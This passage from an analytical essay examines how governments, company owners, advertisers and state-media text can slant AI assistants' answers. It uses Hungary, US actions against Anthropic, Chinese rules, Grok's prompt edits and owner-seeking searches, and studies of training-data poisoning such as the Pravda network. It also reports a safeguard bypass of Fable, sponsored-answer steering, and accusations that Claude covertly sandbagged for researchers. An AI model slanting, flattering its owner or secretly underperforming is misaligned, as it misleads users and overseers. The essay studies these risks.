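State advertising kept the friendly outlets in business. By the late 2010s, many of them got 75–80% of their advertising revenue from the state. A study by the watchdog Mérték Media Monitor, cited in ABC News' *Hungarian journalists feel the pressure lifting after Orbán’s defeat* (2026), found that up to 90% of state advertising revenue went to pro-Fidesz media. Daily News Hungary's *Pro-Orbán TV news programme ends* reports that TV2 made a profit of about 2 billion forints (€5.6 million) last year and received more than 4.6 billion from state advertising.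 With the same costs and no state advertising, it would have lost about 2.6 billion.

Some payments bought content more directly. In *Az Origo fél év alatt félmilliárdot, a Pesti Srácok kétszázmilliót szakított*, Német (2026) uses leaked contracts to show that the ministry of Antal Rogán, a senior Fidesz politician, paid to place experts in talk shows and podcasts.

Népszava was a left-leaning daily newspaper that depended on government advertising. Atlatszo's *As State Billions Have Dried Up, Fidesz’s Media Empire Is Shrinking* says that the government tolerated the paper's critical tone, but that the paper regularly left out certain topics, such as the business of Orbán's family. A test of political lean would have placed Népszava in the opposition, and only a list of missing stories would have revealed the problem. The same could be true of a captured assistant.

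Licensing worked through the Fidesz-nominated Media Council. Klubrádió, a critical talk station, lost its broadcasting frequency in 2021 and had to move online.

Hungary's government did not need to take over the public media, which received about 80 billion forints (€207 million) in public funding in the first half of 2025 alone, according to Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Hungary’s media battlefield ahead of the 2026 election*. Public media include the news agency MTI, which gives its reports to other outlets for free. On the main evening news, opposition politicians got less than 5% of the airtime between February and December 2025. A former reporter described an order to find a doctor who would say on camera that migrants spread disease, according to Reuters' *Orban's media empire crumbles after Hungary election defeat* (2026). Orbán's government denied pressuring the media and said that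 it met EU standards.

### Why capture did not save Orbán

In the simplest version of Besley and Prat's model, a government that captures the media never loses office. Fidesz won four elections in a row, then lost to Tisza by a landslide on 12 April 2026 despite controlling, by most estimates, 80% of the media.

That figure exaggerates its reach. The Euromedia Ownership Monitor considers the pro-government and independent media "about equal in size" and finds large differences between sectors. KESMA published all the regional dailies, but the most popular television channel was the foreign-owned RTL, which reached 36% of people a week, compared with TV2's 24%. The most popular news site was the independent Telex.

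The government never silenced everyone, and the remaining outlets could still break a story. In February 2024 the news site 444 revealed that the president had pardoned a man involved in covering up sexual abuse at a children's home, and the president resigned. Péter Magyar, who later led Tisza to victory, became known when 2.7 million people, in a country of fewer than 10 million, watched his interview on the YouTube channel Partizán. These outlets were cheap to start, and readers' donations helped fund several of them.

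Journalism does not explain the whole result. Reuters mentions economic stagnation alongside corruption, and Magyar campaigned heavily in person and on social media. Fidesz's four earlier victories suggest that partial capture helped it, though nobody can say how the party would have done without that capture.

Audiences did drift away from captured media that withheld the news, as the model predicts. Only 17% of Hungarians trust most news most of the time, the lowest figure among the Reuters Institute's 48 markets, and the least trusted brands were those close to Fidesz. Daily sales of the pro-government tabloid Bors fell from about 70,000 copies in 2015 to 13,000 at the end of 2025. A captured assistant might not lose users in this way, because most people use assistants for emails, homework or code and would have little reason to leave over a few missing sentences about a minister.

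The changes after the vote are some of the best evidence that politics had shaped the coverage. State television gave opposition figures more time within a week, before Magyar had taken office. State advertising stopped almost at once, and Mediaworks announced that it would close Bors and turn most of its county newspapers into weeklies. TV2 took its main news programme off the air.

The new government suspended public radio and television news, replaced much of the management and then let broadcasts resume. The governing party and the opposition now each nominate half the Media Council. But Pester Lloyd's *Ungarns Staatsmedien* (2026) warns that the government's reform of public media writes independence into law while centralising control. A future government could use that structure without having to build it.

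### Comparable levers in the United States

The US government has used or acquired several powers over model providers that work similarly to the Hungarian ones, though the purposes may be quite different.

| Hungarian lever | American counterpart | Important difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| State advertising for friendly outlets | Political conditions on federal AI purchases, July 2025 | Published rules, and time to correct faults |
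| Withholding state money from critics | Order to stop using Anthropic's models, February 2026 | The dispute concerned military use and surveillance |
| Refusing a broadcasting licence | Export controls on two Anthropic models, June 2026 | Lasted 18 days; the stated reason was cybersecurity |
| A regulator that favours the government | Government access before release, since June 2026 | Voluntary on paper |
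| Friendly takeovers and public media | No clear counterpart | – |

The July 2025 order, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), forbids agencies to buy language models whose developers intentionally build in partisan judgements, unless the user asks for those judgements or can readily see them. Contracts must let the agency charge a supplier the cost of removing its model if the supplier breaks the terms and doesn't fix the problem.

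The order's stated reasons include an image generator that changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings, and a model's answer that nobody should "misgender" a person even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. A government can reasonably refuse to buy a product that gets history wrong. But the only dogma the order names is diversity, equity and inclusion, and Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) reports that President Trump said Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models. An official looking for violations would therefore have examples of bias from only one political side.

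The order also says that the government should hesitate to regulate models sold to private customers, and it lets suppliers meet the neutrality rule by disclosing a model's system prompt, specifications or evaluations. If suppliers published those documents, researchers would learn more than they usually can. Still, a provider that trains one model for all its customers might change everyone's answers to satisfy the government.

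The dispute with Anthropic began when the company refused to loosen contract terms that barred the use of its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to be free to use them for any lawful purpose. In February 2026 Trump told federal agencies to stop using the models. The Pentagon also labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which R Street's *The Fable Fiasco* says had never happened to an American company. Anthropic challenged the label in court.

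A military that disagrees with a contract can choose another supplier. But the label also marked the company as a danger to others. Every other provider could see what might happen if it refused.

### Eighteen days without Fable

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that Anthropic withdrew both models for everybody because it can't reliably tell its users' nationalities. Its older models stayed available.

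The department probably used an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public consultation. The government doesn't publish these letters. The department had used them before to block sales of advanced chips to China, but Just Security calls the breadth of this order unprecedented. Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern (quoted in Willison, 2026).

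David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, gave the government's side. He said that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic refused the administration's request to fix the fault or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the flaw was narrow and exposed only minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find. Outsiders don't have the evidence to decide between these accounts.

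Some details suggest that the order was a punishment. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order and linked it to the Pentagon having "kicked [Anthropic] out of our building". Other details suggest that officials had a real security concern and handled it badly. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) recounts that officials let selected partners use Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the restrictions on 30 June. A government intent on breaking the company would probably have kept the restrictions longer. But the government also had other reasons to give way, since a long ban could have damaged confidence in American AI in general.

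Amazon is an investor in Anthropic and one of its suppliers, but has no votes in the company. If Amazon was the source, it may have prompted the government to shut down Anthropic's best products.

Klubrádió's listeners could follow the station online after it lost its frequency. When a government switched Fable off, users in Lisbon or Budapest had no other way to reach the model, and they could not vote in that government's country.

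### Access before release

Ten days before the export controls, Trump signed an order setting up a voluntary framework for giving the government access to advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order followed Anthropic's announcement in April that its Mythos model had exceptional hacking abilities. Trump had delayed an earlier version because he didn't want to threaten America's lead over China, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). The order says it does not authorise mandatory licensing. According to Just Security, the president could not lawfully create a licensing system without authority from Congress.

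The framework has looked less voluntary in practice. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that, under pressure from the administration, it would first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to government-vetted organisations. The government completed the framework in August but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress calls the result licensing that is voluntary "in name only".

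There is a good case for testing dangerous models before release. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued days before the export order that governments should be able to block a model if independent testing shows unacceptable risks. He also wanted protection against political favouritism. A government could use a power to delay releases for either safety or favouritism, and it is hard to tell which when the criteria are secret.

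In one version of Besley and Prat's model, the government can't pay the media but can reward friendly outlets with interviews. An interview is worth less the more outlets get one, so the method works best when there are few outlets. Early clearance for an AI model is a similar reward. If only three or four companies compete at the frontier, a 30-day head start could be worth far more to the company that gets it than it would earn by telling users about a scandal.

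### Leverage is not proof of influence

None of these episodes shows that the US government changed what an assistant says about politics. The Anthropic disputes were about weapons, surveillance and hacking. Only the purchasing order concerns the content of answers. In the best available test of its effect, Brookings quizzed mainstream chatbots and found no evidence that they had become more conservative in response to politics in Washington, except for Grok, whose owner had openly ordered changes.

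The test probably came too early to settle the question. Brookings appears to have tested the chatbots in autumn 2025, but officials had until 20 November to write guidance on the order, and the contract terms were to follow. A quiz about general values would also miss the kind of selective silence that Népszava practised. Providers may avoid topics that could annoy officials even if nobody tells them to, in which case there would be no instruction to leak. Economists have looked for such favours in newspapers by comparing government advertising with coverage of scandals, but a similar test for assistants would need answers collected before and after each decision.

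A capture monitor should therefore give the US government a high score for leverage and separately record its influence on political answers as unproven. A combined score would either imply, without proof, that providers have let the government influence those answers, or hide the risk its leverage already poses.

### China, where the law requires control

In China, published law requires providers to exercise political control over their assistants. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023, require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibit content that incites subversion of state power, undermines national unity or harms the country's image. Their stated aims include encouraging the technology as well as protecting national security and the public interest. Providers of services that could influence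 public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, correct the model by retraining or other means, and report the matter to the authorities.

A technical standard from 2024 sets numerical requirements for these duties. Providers should keep a list of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords and a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. They should reject a source of training text if more than 5% of it is illegal or harmful. The model has to refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of another set, which includes questions about China's political system, history and national heroes. A provider therefore can't pass by refusing all political questions and has to train the model to give acceptable answers.

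Researchers can measure the results by asking Chinese and foreign models the same questions. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) used 145 questions about Chinese politics. DeepSeek refused 36% of them and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32%, while OpenAI's GPT and Meta's Llama models refused less than 3%. When the Chinese models answered, their replies tended to be shorter and less accurate. They also censored more than the foreign models when asked in English, so a shortage of critical text in Chinese can't be the whole explanation.

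Users can tell from a refusal that something is missing, but not from a false or one-sided answer. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported in 2025 that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese government narratives as the comparison American models. The Commerce Department, which runs the center, has an interest in making Chinese competitors look bad, but the center's finding agrees with Pan and Xu's.

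Besley and Prat's formula is of little use here, because the Chinese government doesn't need to pay each provider to stay silent. One law binds them all, so adding a hundred more Chinese assistants would make control almost no harder. Users are better protected when providers answer to different governments. The same reasoning applies to providers under American law, although that law currently contains no comparable list of forbidden political content.

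The Chinese measures exempt services that companies don't offer to the public in mainland China. In practice the restrictions affect those services too, because alignment training builds them into the model. Retraining can sometimes remove them. DeepSeek lets anyone download its models, and in early 2025 the American company Perplexity retrained one to answer questions that the original avoided. But someone who installs DeepSeek's own app still gets the version that Chinese law shaped.

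## How owners, staff and advertisers could bend an assistant

A provider's owner can order a change that slants the assistant's answers, and an engineer may be able to make it alone, whereas a government has to persuade or force the provider to do so. The best-documented cases all concern Grok, the assistant of Elon Musk's company xAI.

### Where an insider can intervene

Suppose an owner wants an assistant to stop mentioning a trade union's objection to a higher retirement age. The owner could have someone write in the system prompt that the union is unreliable. Engineers could also rank the union's website and the newspapers that quote the union lower in retrieval. Or the company could use alignment training to reward answers that leave the union out.

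*From “Googling” to “Asking ChatGPT”* (Çetin, Stanusch and Faddoul, 2025) distinguishes training, which mostly shapes a model before release, from the filters and prompts that companies adjust afterwards, often in a hurry. The table's estimates are rough because companies rarely describe these processes in detail.

| | System prompt | Retrieval ranking | Alignment training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
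| Time needed | Minutes | Hours or days | Days to months |
| People who must know | One, if nobody reviews changes | A few search engineers | Usually a team that prepares data, trains and tests |
| What outsiders can see | The text, if the company publishes it or the model repeats it | The sources shown, but not the ones pushed down | Only the answers |
| What it affects | One product | Answers that use search | Every product built on the model |

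A secret is more likely to get out when more people know it, because any of them might talk. If each has a 5% chance of talking, a secret shared by three people gets out 14% of the time and one shared by 20 people 64% of the time. A careful owner may therefore prefer to alter retrieval ranking, since this needs few people and leaves no text for outsiders to find.

### Grok's four episodes in 2025

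In February 2025, Grok's system prompt contained an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Users found it by asking Grok who spread the most misinformation on X, Musk's social network, and what instructions it was following. VentureBeat's *xAI's new Grok 3 model criticized for blocking sources* credits screenshots of Grok's answers to a user known as Wyatt Walls.

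Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reports that xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin said an employee who had come from OpenAI added the line without asking anyone, and that Musk was not involved. xAI removed the line as soon as users complained, and Euronews (2025) confirmed the removal. The company did not say when the employee had added it, but Grok 3 had been available for only about a week. The instruction did not work very well, since Grok still named Musk as "a notable contender" in one archived conversation.

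The next change was much more obvious. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone altered the prompt of the Grok account that answers questions on X. For several hours, the account brought up "white genocide" in South Africa when replying to questions about baseball, animals and taxes. Czopek (2025) points out in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that Musk and Trump were promoting this unfounded claim at the time.

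xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" and said that whoever made it had circumvented the review process for prompt changes. Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* notes that the company did not disclose who was responsible. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* describes long-standing suspicions that Musk or his lieutenants meddled with Grok's answers. The public evidence can't settle whether they did so in this case.

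Over the 4 July weekend, xAI officially changed the prompt, telling Grok to assume that media viewpoints are biased and not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims. Fortune (2025) reported that users soon noticed a shift to the right. One answer called electing more Democrats "detrimental" and cited the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, xAI also updated some of the code behind the Grok account on X. The next day Grok publicly posted antisemitic remarks, recommended Hitler as the person to deal with "anti-white hate" and called itself "MechaHitler". Musk first said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". The company later gave a different explanation, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. It said the update had accidentally restored old instructions and had run for 16 hours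 before xAI disabled the bot.

Grok 4 came out on 9 July, and within two days users noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before giving its own. The programmer Willison (2025), in *Grok*, reproduced this on the first attempt by asking which side it supported in the Israel–Palestine conflict, in one word. Grok's visible reasoning included a search for Musk's posts on the conflict, and it answered "Israel". When another user asked the same question, Grok searched for its own earlier opinions instead and answered "Palestine". The Decoder also reports searches for Musk's views on abortion, immigration and the First Amendment.

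Nothing in the system prompt mentioned Musk. Willison guessed that the model identified the owner of the company that built it and searched for his views. xAI confirmed this on 15 July and added a line to the prompt requiring "independent analysis", so the behaviour lasted up to six days. Apparently nobody had ordered it. A newspaper editor who guesses what the owner wants can produce the same result, but the editor is aware of doing so.

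### How far a prompt can move the answers

xAI blamed employees in February and May, but Musk has also had Grok changed openly. In July 2025 a user asked for the biggest threat to Western civilisation, and Grok's answer was misinformation and disinformation. Musk called this "idiotic" and promised to fix it in the morning. Brookings reports that he released a new version the next day, which answered "sub-replacement fertility rates".

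The New York Times measured the wider effect by asking Grok 41 political questions under the different system prompts xAI had used over time. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*, one question was whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. Grok declined to answer without "neutral statistics" under the May prompt, but associated the left with more violent incidents under the 6 July prompt.

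By 11 July, more than half of Grok's answers had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy. But about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues, according to the newspaper's findings quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). A business version without these instructions gave much more neutral answers, similar to those of ChatGPT and Gemini.

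Brookings thinks further training most likely caused Grok's shift. The newspaper's test suggests prompts alone could have caused much of it, although training may have contributed. But prompts clearly give an owner only coarse control. On 12 July, after several hours of trying to fix Grok with the system prompt, Musk complained of "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", in a post reproduced in Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler*. He expected the next foundation model to be much better. An owner who wants finer control will probably turn to training, which leaves outsiders no instructions to read.

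### Later episodes

In November 2025, Grok's posts called Musk fitter than the basketball player LeBron James and smarter than Einstein. Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise* reported that xAI appeared to be deleting the posts. Musk said users had manipulated the model. But The Daily Beast's *Musk makes his Hitler loving chatbot praise him as a handsome genius* found that many of the questions were open-ended, so manipulation can't explain all the praise.

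An assistant's strange answers don't always serve its owner. In August 2026, Grok produced false accusations against Musk himself. Its replies attributed them to a "prompt-injection glitch", meaning that outsiders had slipped instructions into the text it read (IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026)), but a chatbot's account of its own failure is weak evidence.

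Other providers can also change their models without telling users. An example unrelated to news is from June 2026, when Fortune reported accusations of "secret sabotage" against Anthropic because Claude Fable 5 silently limited its capabilities for AI researchers and developers.

In an October 2026 study, before the American midterm elections, the research group Convovo and Tapan Parikh of Cornell University asked OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and xAI's Grok 4.7 whom to vote for in 479 races. They asked three times per race, through the API, and told the models to name one candidate. The figures come from Yam News's *AI也有政黨傾向？* (2026) and Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026).

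| | GPT-6.1 Sol | Grok 4.7 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| With search: choices between the two main parties | 97% Democrat | 92% Republican |
| With search: refusals, out of 1,437 answers | 313 | 375 |
| Without search: 30 races | 24 Democrat, 1 Republican, 5 refusals | 3 Democrat, 27 refusals |

Parikh concludes that GPT's choice is largely "in the weights", the numbers a model learns in training, while Grok's depends on what it searches for and finds. Grok cited a conservative Christian voting guide in 39% of its answers and the website of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, in 23%. An auditor who tested Grok without search would have found almost no Republican lean. Reading only GPT's sources would not have shown where its lean came from.

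The study doesn't show that anyone at either company intended these results. It also forced a choice that the ordinary ChatGPT and Grok apps declined to make. OpenAI objected that the test does not reflect normal use, though Parikh says simple prompts got similar recommendations from the apps.

The researchers also found about 1,240 extra tokens, or roughly 900 words, in a request to Grok's API. Users could neither see nor remove this text. It may contain only instructions for using search, but outsiders can't check.

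### Advertisers and the answer

Musk has political reasons to care about Grok's answers. Other providers may feel more pressure from advertisers. Google began showing adverts in AI Overviews on desktop in May 2025, and OpenAI announced adverts in ChatGPT in January 2026. The ChatGPT advertising pilot reportedly reached annualised revenue of about $100 million within six weeks, according to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026).

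OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* promises that adverts do not influence answers and are always clearly labelled. The adverts appear below answers for some users on the free tier and Go, the cheapest paid plan. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said, "we will not accept money to influence the answer ChatGPT gives you" (quoted in The Hans India's *OpenAI Begins Testing Ads on ChatGPT, Promises Answers Will Stay Independent*).

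Other companies handle adverts differently. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) compares their published policies. Microsoft separates adverts from Copilot's answers, while Google can place them above, below and, in some countries, inside AI Overviews. Meta may use people's conversations with its assistant to choose the adverts they see elsewhere on its platforms. The paper found no public documentation of a working system that auctions space inside the text of an answer.

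OpenAI auctions the space below the assistant's answer. Advertisers pay per view or per click, and the system weighs each bid by how well the advert fits the conversation. In a typical auction of this kind, a bank that bids €4 with a relevance of 0.5 scores 2.0, and a pension adviser who bids €3 with a relevance of 0.8 scores 2.4. The adviser wins and pays just enough to match the bank's score, which is 2.0/0.8, or €2.50. Even if adverts don't affect the answer, the answer helps determine which advert fits. That gives the provider a mild reason to prefer answers that lead towards a purchase.

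No published test has established whether OpenAI keeps its promise in the live product, but experiments show that the models themselves offer little protection. In a study by Wu and colleagues, most of 23 leading models recommended a sponsored flight at about twice the price when the company running the assistant gently steered them towards it. *Just Ask for a Table* re-examined that study in new tests. A request of about 30 tokens from the user cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average in ten open-source models, and to zero in two OpenAI models.

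A table of flights helps because the user knows that there are other flights to compare. A table would help much less if someone asked about a bank and never learned that it was under investigation. OpenAI lets free users opt out of adverts in exchange for fewer messages, so researchers could test for such omissions by asking the same questions from accounts with and without adverts. If advertisers got more favourable answers only in the accounts with adverts, the separation between adverts and answers would have failed. A provider that favoured its advertisers in everyone's answers would still pass this test, so the researchers would also need to compare answers before and after a company started to advertise.

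Newspapers have faced this conflict for much longer, and they usually protect against it by separating the people who sell adverts from the people who write. This fails when one advertiser is too important to lose, as the Hungarian state was for Népszava.

When thousands of advertisers bid in an auction, each should be easier to replace, so a single company probably has less power over ChatGPT than a large local employer has over a local newspaper. But when a newspaper drops a story, the reporter who wrote it knows and can complain or resign. An assistant has no reporter to object, and one sentence added to its system prompt could protect an advertiser in millions of conversations.

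### Which safeguards have events tested?

After the May episode, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on the software site GitHub, stop staff from changing them without review, and set up a team to watch for bad answers around the clock (Engadget, *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*).

A lone employee had already bypassed review once by then. Stricter review might stop another employee from doing so, but not the owner, who can approve a change or replace the people who refuse. July's "politically incorrect" line was official policy, so review would not necessarily have blocked it.

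The July posts continued for most of a day despite the monitoring. It is unclear whether the promised team was fully in place by then.

Publishing the prompts has worked best. Journalists reported the new July instructions the day before the Hitler posts, and in mid-July Willison (2025) linked to the exact lines xAI had added to stop the searches for Musk's views. But the published text does not always show everything that shapes an assistant's answers. The July update brought back instructions that xAI said it had retired, and no line in the prompt had told Grok to look up Musk's opinions.

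OpenAI and Anthropic also publish long documents on how their models should behave. Outsiders can hold the companies to these documents, and to OpenAI's promise about adverts. But a published standard doesn't show whether the company is meeting it, so its value depends on someone testing the assistant's answers.

Boards and trusts could restrain an owner or chief executive in ways that staff cannot. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, for example, elects most of the company's directors, who could dismiss a chief executive for slanting Claude's answers. The directors would first have to discover the slant, and no publicly known case has tested whether this check works.

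None of the Grok episodes has tested whistleblower protection, because users rather than employees exposed them all. Whistleblower laws usually protect people who report crimes or dangers to the public. Quietly ranking one party's newspapers lower may not count as either, so an engineer who revealed it could be sued for leaking trade secrets.

### Are only the clumsy cases known?

These episodes could be reassuring, because users exposed each one within hours or days and xAI had to explain itself every time. On this view, interference embarrasses a company so quickly that competition will deter it.

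Exposure followed quickly, but it is less clear that users punished xAI. Grok 3 reached the top of Apple's app store around the time of the February episode, and after the July scandal xAI kept instructing Grok to distrust the media. Some customers may want an assistant that shares Musk's politics.

We also can't infer much about undiscovered cases from how quickly the known ones were discovered. Suppose insiders at various companies interfered 20 times, ten times crudely and ten times subtly, and outsiders had a 90% chance of noticing each crude case but only a 5% chance of noticing each subtle one. On average, outsiders would notice nine of the crude cases, and they would probably notice none of the subtle ones. The public record would look almost the same if the subtle cases had never happened, so we can't use it to judge whether subtle interference is common or rare.

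Grok's gradual shift to the right in 2025 was only partly visible. Musk had announced his general aim, but most of the individual answers were unremarkable, and the change was measured only when a newspaper tested Grok with 41 questions and a set of its old system prompts. Reporters could not have run the same test on an assistant whose provider kept its prompts secret. They would have had even less evidence if Musk had not complained to anyone, had left the prompt unchanged and had told an engineer to lower a few newspapers in the search ranking.

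## How outsiders can influence assistants through the text they read

A government can also influence an assistant's answers without contacting anyone at the company, by controlling what the press publishes.

Suppose a state news agency reports the retirement vote in the minister's words and offers the report for free, as Hungary's MTI did with its reports. Hundreds of websites publish it. Crawlers collect those pages as training data, and an assistant that searches the web finds the same version almost everywhere. The assistant may then tell users that the reform "secures pensions", even though nobody has captured its provider.

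The effect depends on how much else people have written in that language. If state outlets publish 800 articles about the reform and independent outlets publish 200, the state supplies 80% of the articles. In a language with 20,000 independent articles, the same 800 would make up about 4%. State media text is plentiful. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) describes a dataset of 118 million state media articles.

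State text also spreads through outlets that the state doesn't own. *Exposing the obscured influence of state-controlled media via causal inference* estimates that when other Russian outlets used a quotation after state media had used it, they did so because of the state media about 24% of the time. The figure was similar for the independent radio station Echo of Moscow. Removing state websites from the training data would therefore leave some of the state's material in.

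### Tracing state media in training data

*State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports six studies, most of them about China, that trace this influence from the text models are trained on to the answers they give. Companies don't disclose their training data, so the researchers searched CulturaX, an open collection of web text for training models. They compared its Chinese documents with newspaper articles scripted by the state and with articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, the Communist Party's official study app.

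The comparison used sequences of five consecutive words. According to *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?*, a page on the study's companion website, a document counted as a match if its similarity to a state article was at least 0.2 on a 0-to-1 scale. Two texts of equal length with no repeated sequences would reach 0.2 if they shared one sequence in five. Unrelated articles would hardly ever share that many.

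About 3.1 million of the 189.5 million Chinese documents matched, or 1.64%, which is roughly 41 times the share that came from Chinese Wikipedia. The share was much higher for politics, reaching 24% among documents that mentioned the party's plenums (meetings of its central committee). A model trained on this collection would get much of its information about the party from the party itself, but would learn about cooking mostly from ordinary websites.

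The researchers then tested whether commercial models had learned such text. They gave OpenAI's and Anthropic's models the first half of distinctive state-media phrases, and the models supplied the second half 3–10% of the time, at least as often as they completed phrases from ordinary web pages. The phrases were probably in the models' training data, though the test can't show which websites they came from.

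The researchers tested how state text affects answers by giving Llama 2, an open model from Meta, extra training on different sets of documents. After training on 6,400 state-scripted articles, the model answered Chinese-language questions about China more favourably than the original in about 80% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no change. Good Authority quoted one answer that ended with "China is a democratic country."

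The 80% figure overstates the effect of the scripts. *How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses* shows that extra training on general web text also made the answers more favourable, though by less. Good Authority adds that documents used late in training affect models more, so the same articles would probably matter less if a company mixed them in from the start. The experiment is good evidence that the scripts make answers more favourable, but weak evidence of how much they would do so in commercial models. The effect also spread to other languages, most strongly to Japanese and traditional Chinese, which share characters with the simplified Chinese used on the mainland.

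### The same question in two languages

If commercial models learned about China partly from its state media, their answers should be more favourable in Chinese than in English. Nine people compared pairs of answers without knowing which language each came from, and judged the Chinese answer more favourable in 75.3% of cases.

The last study covered 37 other countries. The researchers chose languages with at least 70% of their speakers in one country, which excludes languages such as Spanish, in which no single government controls most of the press (Hendrix 2026, *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda*). They put about 135 questions per country to each model in English and in the local language, and another model judged which answer reflected better on the country's leaders or institutions (*Cross-National Audit*). The less press freedom a country had, the more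 often the local-language answer was the more favorable one. In countries with a free press, language made little difference.

Those tests date from 2023 and 2024. Messing, one of the researchers, has since repeated them on 2026 models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Across 38 countries (probably the original 37 plus China), press freedom and pro-government answers had a very strong negative correlation (−0.89). Every model still answered more favourably about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English.

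The newer models also completed state-media phrases far more often than the older ones. But *Memorization Evidence* notes that the newer models received different instructions and were allowed answers four times as long, so part of the increase may come from these differences in testing.

A correlation of −0.89 means that countries follow the pattern closely, but the slant could still be small, and something other than press control could be causing it. Unfree countries may, for example, have less text online or stronger customs of writing politely about leaders. The evidence for a causal link comes mainly from the Chinese studies, which found the text in the data and changed a model's answers by adding more of it.

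Carragher (2026), in *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited*, counted how often AI search systems cited a country's own state-controlled outlets in real conversations. These outlets received 16.7% of the citations when people asked in the country's language and 6.0% when they asked in English. Russia and China account for most of the difference. A separate test that gave ten countries equal weight found no significant preference for state media, so it is unclear whether the pattern holds in other countries.

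This form of influence does the most harm to people whose press is already captured. Someone who reads a state newspaper sees its name at the top of the page, but an assistant, in a phrase Hendrix quotes from the study, "severs information and opinion from their source". Chatbot users in Turkey or Hong Kong who ask whether a news source is reliable may get an answer shaped by the press they are trying to check. Asking in English might reduce the slant, but for Hungary it also removed most domestic newsrooms from the citations.

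### The dispute over the Pravda network

Chinese newspapers presumably write mainly for Chinese readers, so their influence on chatbots may be a side effect. The Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites, seems to influence chatbots more deliberately. Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* reports that the network has about 150 sites, which published over 3.6 million articles in 2024. The sites mostly copy Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers. One of them had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day, according to The Decoder. The American Sunlight Project, a research group, warned that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots instead of people, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). The group calls this "LLM grooming".

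In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, asked ten chatbots about 15 false stories from the network. It reported that the chatbots repeated the claims in 33% of answers.

*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a study in Harvard Kennedy School's Misinformation Review, disputes this. It criticises NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts, for using obscure ones, and for counting some answers in which the chatbot had flagged the claim as disinformation. In April 2025 its researchers put 13 prompts to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern, four times in each city. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim, 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site, and only four did both.

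Of the 34 citations, 14 came from five of NewsGuard's prompts and 20 from five other prompts about equally obscure claims, such as details of supposed biological laboratories in Armenia. The three prompts about well-known falsehoods produced none. The researchers conclude that chatbots cite the network mainly on subjects where reliable outlets have published little or nothing (a "data void").

This explains the results well, but it doesn't rule out grooming. A network that wanted to influence chatbots would succeed first on subjects that nobody else covers, and it could create such subjects by inventing stories. The study itself says that some voids may be artificial. NewsGuard's McKenzie Sadeghi likewise argues in Lawfare that some failures are accidental and others result from deliberate attempts. The disagreement is mainly about how often ordinary users would see the network's claims,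 and less about whether chatbots can repeat them. The critics have the better evidence on how often users would see them, since few people ask about obscure laboratories, but their test was small and used only English prompts on a single day.

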